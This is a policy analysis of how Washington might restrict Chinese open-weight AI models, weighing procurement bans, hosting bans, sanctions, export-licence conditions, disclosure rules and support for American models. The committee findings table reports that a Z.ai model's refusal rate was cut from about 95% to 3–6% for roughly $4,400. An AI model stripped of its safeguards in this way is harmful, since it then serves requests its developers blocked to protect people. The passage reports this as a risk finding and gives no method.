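| Leave use free | None needed | The rule for private companies | None |
| Ban in government procurement | Defence legislation and contract terms | In force for DeepSeek at the Pentagon, wider ban proposed | None, unless its companies sell to the US government |
| Ban named models | Commerce Department powers over foreign technology | Proposed | Loses them on American clouds, keeps them on its own chips |
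| Put developers on the Entity List | Export regulations | In force for Z.ai, considered for others | Very little |
| Sanction developers | Emergency economic powers | Threatened | Could not safely pay the developer in dollars |
| Attach model conditions to chip exports | Terms of export licences | Absent from the public terms of the Gulf deals | Has to choose between the chips and the model |
| Require disclosure of model origin | Undecided | Under discussion | Learns what is inside the American software it buys |
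| Support American open-weight models | Bills, federal computing and purchasing | Bill through a House subcommittee | Gains another option |

### Leaving use free

The White House's 2026 framework for reviewing new AI models is voluntary and deals with closed models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

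The US government came close to adopting a harder policy in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarizes New York Times reporting that senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After technology companies protested, the administration shifted its focus to making American models more competitive.

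In November, US officials had still not punished DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that they had "stopped short" of punishing Chinese AI companies, which overlooks the Commerce Department's blacklisting of Z.ai in January 2025. Trump's warm tone when he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November also makes a sudden ban less likely.

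### Banning Chinese models in government work

The clearest restriction in force covers the Pentagon. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires it to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Senator Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in a July letter to the Commerce Secretary that the ban also applies to contractors, and that other agencies have blocked DeepSeek internally. Cotton wants the restrictions to cover more Chinese models and the contractor ban to extend to the whole government.

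The current rules are patchy. AsiaOne cites a September report that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Downloaded weights are less of an obstacle to this ban than to others, because the government can make suppliers certify what they use and can sue those that lie. But a supplier may not know that it is using a Chinese model. Cotton points out that defence companies write software with Cursor, whose Composer 2 model is based on Kimi. A ban on Chinese models would therefore require Cursor to tell its customers what Composer 2 is based on.

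A procurement ban has little direct effect abroad. But an American cloud company might find it simpler to drop a Chinese model everywhere than to keep separate catalogues for federal and other customers.

### Banning named models

A wider ban would probably rely on the Commerce Department's Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme, which can block technology supplied by foreign adversaries. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law compels it to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category, technology for internet-connected cars, from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The department could use either approach to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models.

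Cutting off Kaspersky as a supplier was enough because its software loses most of its value without constant updates, but a downloaded model doesn't need updates. The article, by a former State Department official, acknowledges that a ban cannot recall weights that have already been downloaded. It recommends publishing test results before imposing restrictions so that the restrictions don't look arbitrary.

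The department could enforce a hosting ban against inference providers because they advertise the models they sell. Private copies are much harder to find because they can cost so little to run. A ban could move Chinese models from well-known providers to private servers, where officials would know even less about them. A ban on possessing the weights would face a court challenge, because American courts have treated computer code as speech.

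In 2025 the administration considered an order less strict than a ban, which would let American companies host Chinese models if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Since nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor, most providers would probably treat the order as a ban.

A hosting ban would probably cover Amazon's servers in Jakarta as well as those in Virginia. An Indonesian bank that uses DeepSeek through Bedrock would have to find another provider. A bank with its own Nvidia B300 chips could keep running the model, though Nvidia might stop publishing converted weights and kernels for new Chinese models.

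### Blacklisting or sanctioning the developers

The Entity List names foreign companies that need a US licence to receive American goods and technology. It controls what people send to a company, and downloading a model sends the company nothing. After Z.ai was listed, Amazon began selling its GLM-4.7 model, and the Commerce Department's own testers downloaded GLM-5.2. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* says a listing "would effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", but Z.ai's experience suggests otherwise.

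A listing still hurts the developer, which loses legal access to American chips and unpublished American software. It is best understood as another chip control, and it has little effect on a ministry abroad that already has the weights.

Financial sanctions would be much stronger, because they generally forbid Americans to do business with the target. Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that steal American technology through distillation. A bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would require the government to identify the offenders and consider both penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

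The effect of sanctions would depend on the model's licence. An American provider can serve DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence without paying or contacting DeepSeek, so sanctions might change very little. A large provider of Kimi K3 needs an agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions would make that agreement illegal. A Gulf cloud company would have a similar problem, because its dollar payments to Moonshot would usually pass through American banks.

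Sanctions of this kind rest on a 1977 emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and an American provider would surely argue that it also covers model weights.

The accusation behind the sanctions is also disputed. Moonshot denies copying other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in September, after that article appeared, so the government's case no longer rests only on officials' social media posts.

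The article proposes that American laboratories take such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. The commission probably cannot block model weights, because they arrive electronically and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission has no power over data sent that way.

### Requiring companies to disclose the model

The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim is to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It is unclear whether the plan has much support or would become a formal rule.

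Companies can disclose their use of Chinese models without anyone recalling the weights, but only if they know where their models came from. A disclosure rule would also have to define a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters told its own news agency that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. The American model Inkling drew on Kimi K2.5 in training but isn't built on its weights. Customers would learn very little from a label that treated both like an unmodified copy of DeepSeek. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also objects that labels mean nothing without public test results.

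A simple label also doesn't show how much a company relies on the model. Airbnb says its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", although its chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied a lot on Qwen. Both statements could be true, and a rule requiring companies to disclose each model's share of requests would let outsiders check.

This is the least harmful of the restrictive options for buyers abroad, and it could help them. A European company that buys an American coding tool would learn whether the tool uses a Chinese model.

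### Attaching model conditions to chip exports

BIS can set conditions on export licences, so it could require buyers to promise not to run Chinese models on American chips. This would directly address the paradox that selling American chips helps Chinese models spread. The bills in the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China’s History of AI Chip Smuggling* instead address who gets the chips. One would require licences for advanced chips going to countries of concern, another would tie export limits to China's own production, and a third would give BIS clear authority over cloud access.

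A licence condition barring Chinese models would work only where the buyer needs a licence, as in the Gulf states and the five countries that the November rule added. American cloud companies are exempt from the licence requirement in those five countries, so Amazon could keep selling DeepSeek in Jakarta while an Indonesian competitor could not.

Checking compliance would be harder than writing the condition. A seller or inspector has roughly four methods:

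- **Visiting the data centre.** An operator can replace Kimi K3 with an American model before the inspector arrives. At 10 gigabytes per second, loading 1.4 terabytes takes less than two and a half minutes.
- **Making the chips report what they run.** Nvidia's recent chips can produce a signed record showing that approved software is running, and this could include a checksum of the weights. But every round of fine-tuning changes the checksum. A ministry that updates five applications each month would need 60 approvals a year.
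- **Watching the chips' activity.** Kimi K3's 93 layers and 896 experts probably leave a recognizable pattern of calculations. Designs spread between laboratories, however. Mistral's Large 3, a French model, closely follows the design of DeepSeek V3, so this method could accuse the wrong buyer.
- **Comparing the weights.** Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's numbers close to the original, so an inspector with the file could usually tell where it came from. A ministry that fine-tuned the model on confidential records would have good reason to refuse, because models can reveal parts of their training data.

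The condition is enforceable against a large company such as G42 or Humain if it sells access publicly, because its product list shows which models it offers, customers can test them, and it will want more chips next year. For a ministry's internal service, compliance depends almost entirely on a promise.

Most large buyers could not switch to Chinese chips soon. A buyer would need 70,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs to match the memory of the 35,000 GB300s that G42 or Humain may buy, and about 158,000 to match their eight-bit speed. The larger number is nearly as many as DeepSeek has reportedly ordered in total, and about a tenth of Huawei's planned output for 2026.

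Small buyers could switch to Huawei most easily. Sixteen 950DTs have enough memory for Kimi K3, and Huawei could spare that many for a ministry it wanted as a customer. The condition would therefore be hardest to enforce against small buyers, and each one that switched would be using Huawei's chips as well as the Chinese model.

The possible gain is also limited. If a ministry replaces Kimi with Amazon's Ergo on its own servers, no American company earns anything from the switch, because both models are free to download for that use. Washington would gain some influence over which model the ministry uses, at the risk of losing a chip sale. It would also have to explain why companies in California may run Kimi but a ministry in Abu Dhabi may not. The condition looks like the worst of the options, except perhaps as a narrow term in a few very large deals.

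### Who wants what, and what each stands to gain

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft led companies including Meta and Palantir in an open letter urging policymakers to promote open-weight models. The letter doesn't mention China (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). But the companies asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", and most of the best such models are Chinese. The letter had 179 signatories before OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined.

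Nearly all the signers have money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, explains that Nvidia sells more chips when more people can run capable models. If OpenAI and Anthropic move to their own chips, users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon earn money from cloud customers whichever models those customers run. Replit, a coding company, builds its products on other companies' models, and its president welcomed the "price pressure" from Chinese models.

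OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". But The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework. The reporting relies largely on unnamed officials and industry figures, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's signature. Both could be true, since a company can support open models in general and still want limits on Chinese ones.

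Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on July 27 that banning open models would be protectionist and ineffective. He instead wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, action against distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's argument about security, saying he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Anthropic declined to comment on the reported lobbying.

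Cheap Chinese models undercut the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and both companies were planning to sell shares to the public. Limits on chips and distillation would slow their Chinese competitors without any ban. This commercial interest doesn't make Amodei's arguments wrong, just as Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't refute the letter. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and suggests that Anthropic's policy would in practice ban Chinese models over unproven copying claims, but this is the article's inference, since Amodei's stated position contains no such ban.

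Cotton has no obvious commercial interest, but the letter relies on a weak estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The estimate comes from *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, and probably holds only for start-ups that already use open-weight models.

The two Just Security articles agree that the government should test Chinese models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would give every capable model, American or Chinese, the same tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Models that passed could enter the market. The article points out that China already requires approval before a company offers a model to the public. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would also measure ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, use the results to justify restrictions, and target the Chinese developers with chip controls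 and sanctions.

Testing requires money but not Beijing's consent, because anyone can download the weights. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology $10 million in fiscal year 2026 to evaluate Chinese models, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). *Test, Standardize, Restrict* puts the cost of a proper testing centre at $60 million a year.

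Each plan has a weak point. Under *Regulate, Don’t Ban*, the government could withdraw a model from providers after finding a new flaw, but not from people who already have the file. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That prediction seems too strong, since GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well in the government's own tests.

### What the House committees found

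The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20. The committees drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, on classified briefings, and on closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. They also consulted American frontier AI developers, some of which compete with the models under investigation. Bot Mutiny found no allegation that the three companies had broken any law.

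The table gives the five findings with the main public evidence for each:

| Finding | Main public evidence | Where it is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Americans already use Chinese open models widely, and much of this is hard to track | 41% of downloads from the leading repository, and three company cases | Downloads don't measure use, and the three companies are not a sample |
| Cost, customization and performance drive adoption, and the US lacks a competitive alternative | Best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones | The ranking predates Ergo |
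| Much Chinese progress rests on copied American abilities, and American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories | The September advisory, and a press report of $500 million a year in data sales | Neither shows how much of a model's ability comes from copying |
| Beijing uses open release to create dependence, and has begun to charge | State policy documents, developers' losses, stricter licences | DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately |
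| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss them | Someone cut one Z.ai model's refusals from about 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400 | People can strip the safeguards from American open models too |

DoorDash's evidence is the most useful for judging dependence. The company estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system would take up to six months. That is a real burden, but it concerns one of 25 model families and does not support the comparison with Huawei's telecom equipment.

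The committees also searched Chinese military procurement records. IANS reports that a July tender for a cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that a second project specified offline use of four Chinese companies' models. These records show that the Chinese military values the models, but not that Airbnb's use of Qwen helps the military, which can download open models whatever Americans do. Chinese military researchers have also built on Meta's Llama.

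The House Homeland Security Committee presents the attacks on South Korean banks in September and October as an early warning. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A ban on American companies' use of DeepSeek would not have prevented these attacks either, because criminals ignore such bans. Some of the committees' evidence is in a classified annex, so the public evidence may be weaker than what members of Congress have seen.

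The 12 recommendations fall into five groups:

- build an American alternative
- know which models are running
- share threat information and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit copying
- set durable rules and work with allies

The committees want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They don't appear to recommend a general ban on private use, so their proposals are milder than the foreword suggests. The findings best support the proposals on record-keeping and testing, since the committees needed seven months and the companies' cooperation to learn what three of the companies were running.

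### How good the American alternative is now

American open models have improved since the committees finished their work. Amazon's Ergo, released since then, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about 12 weeks of progress. At four bits per weight, Ergo takes up about 550 gigabytes, so unlike the larger Kimi K3, it fits on a server with eight H200s. A country with older American chips might therefore prefer Ergo even though it scores lower.

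Other American open models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Reflection AI's Beam. One good release from Amazon doesn't guarantee another, and a company that sells closed models or cloud services can stop publishing weights when that suits it, as Alibaba did for several months.

The government could make such releases more likely. The committee chairmen asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on September 1. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models and identify what is holding them back, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act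 Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, also favour support for open models and incentives for permissive licences.

The computing for a final training run is cheap by government standards. Training a model of Ergo's size on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 million hours on a B300 that sustains 1,000 trillion operations per second. That would cost about $4 million at SemiAnalysis' rate for a very large cloud company. Experiments, data and staff cost far more, but even $400 million, a hundred times the computing cost, is less than a tenth of the $5 billion for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment.

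Support for American models needs no enforcement and takes nothing away from buyers abroad. It would not stop anyone from choosing a Chinese model that is cheaper or better, so it works only if the American models are good. The most practical policy for Washington seems to be to combine this support with regular public testing and a ban on Chinese models in sensitive government work, and none of the three requires finding out what is running on someone else's server.

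### What buyer countries' governments have said

Several governments have distinguished between DeepSeek's app and its weights. In January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. The Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025 but exempted open models run locally without contacting the company's servers. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices because of the security risk.

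Others object to the content of the answers, which local hosting does not change. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. A government with that concern can test a model on the country's history and politics before choosing it.

The United States seems to have objected to Malaysia's retracted DeepSeek project mainly because of its Huawei chips. If Washington started objecting to the model as well, a government in Malaysia's position would have less reason to choose American chips.
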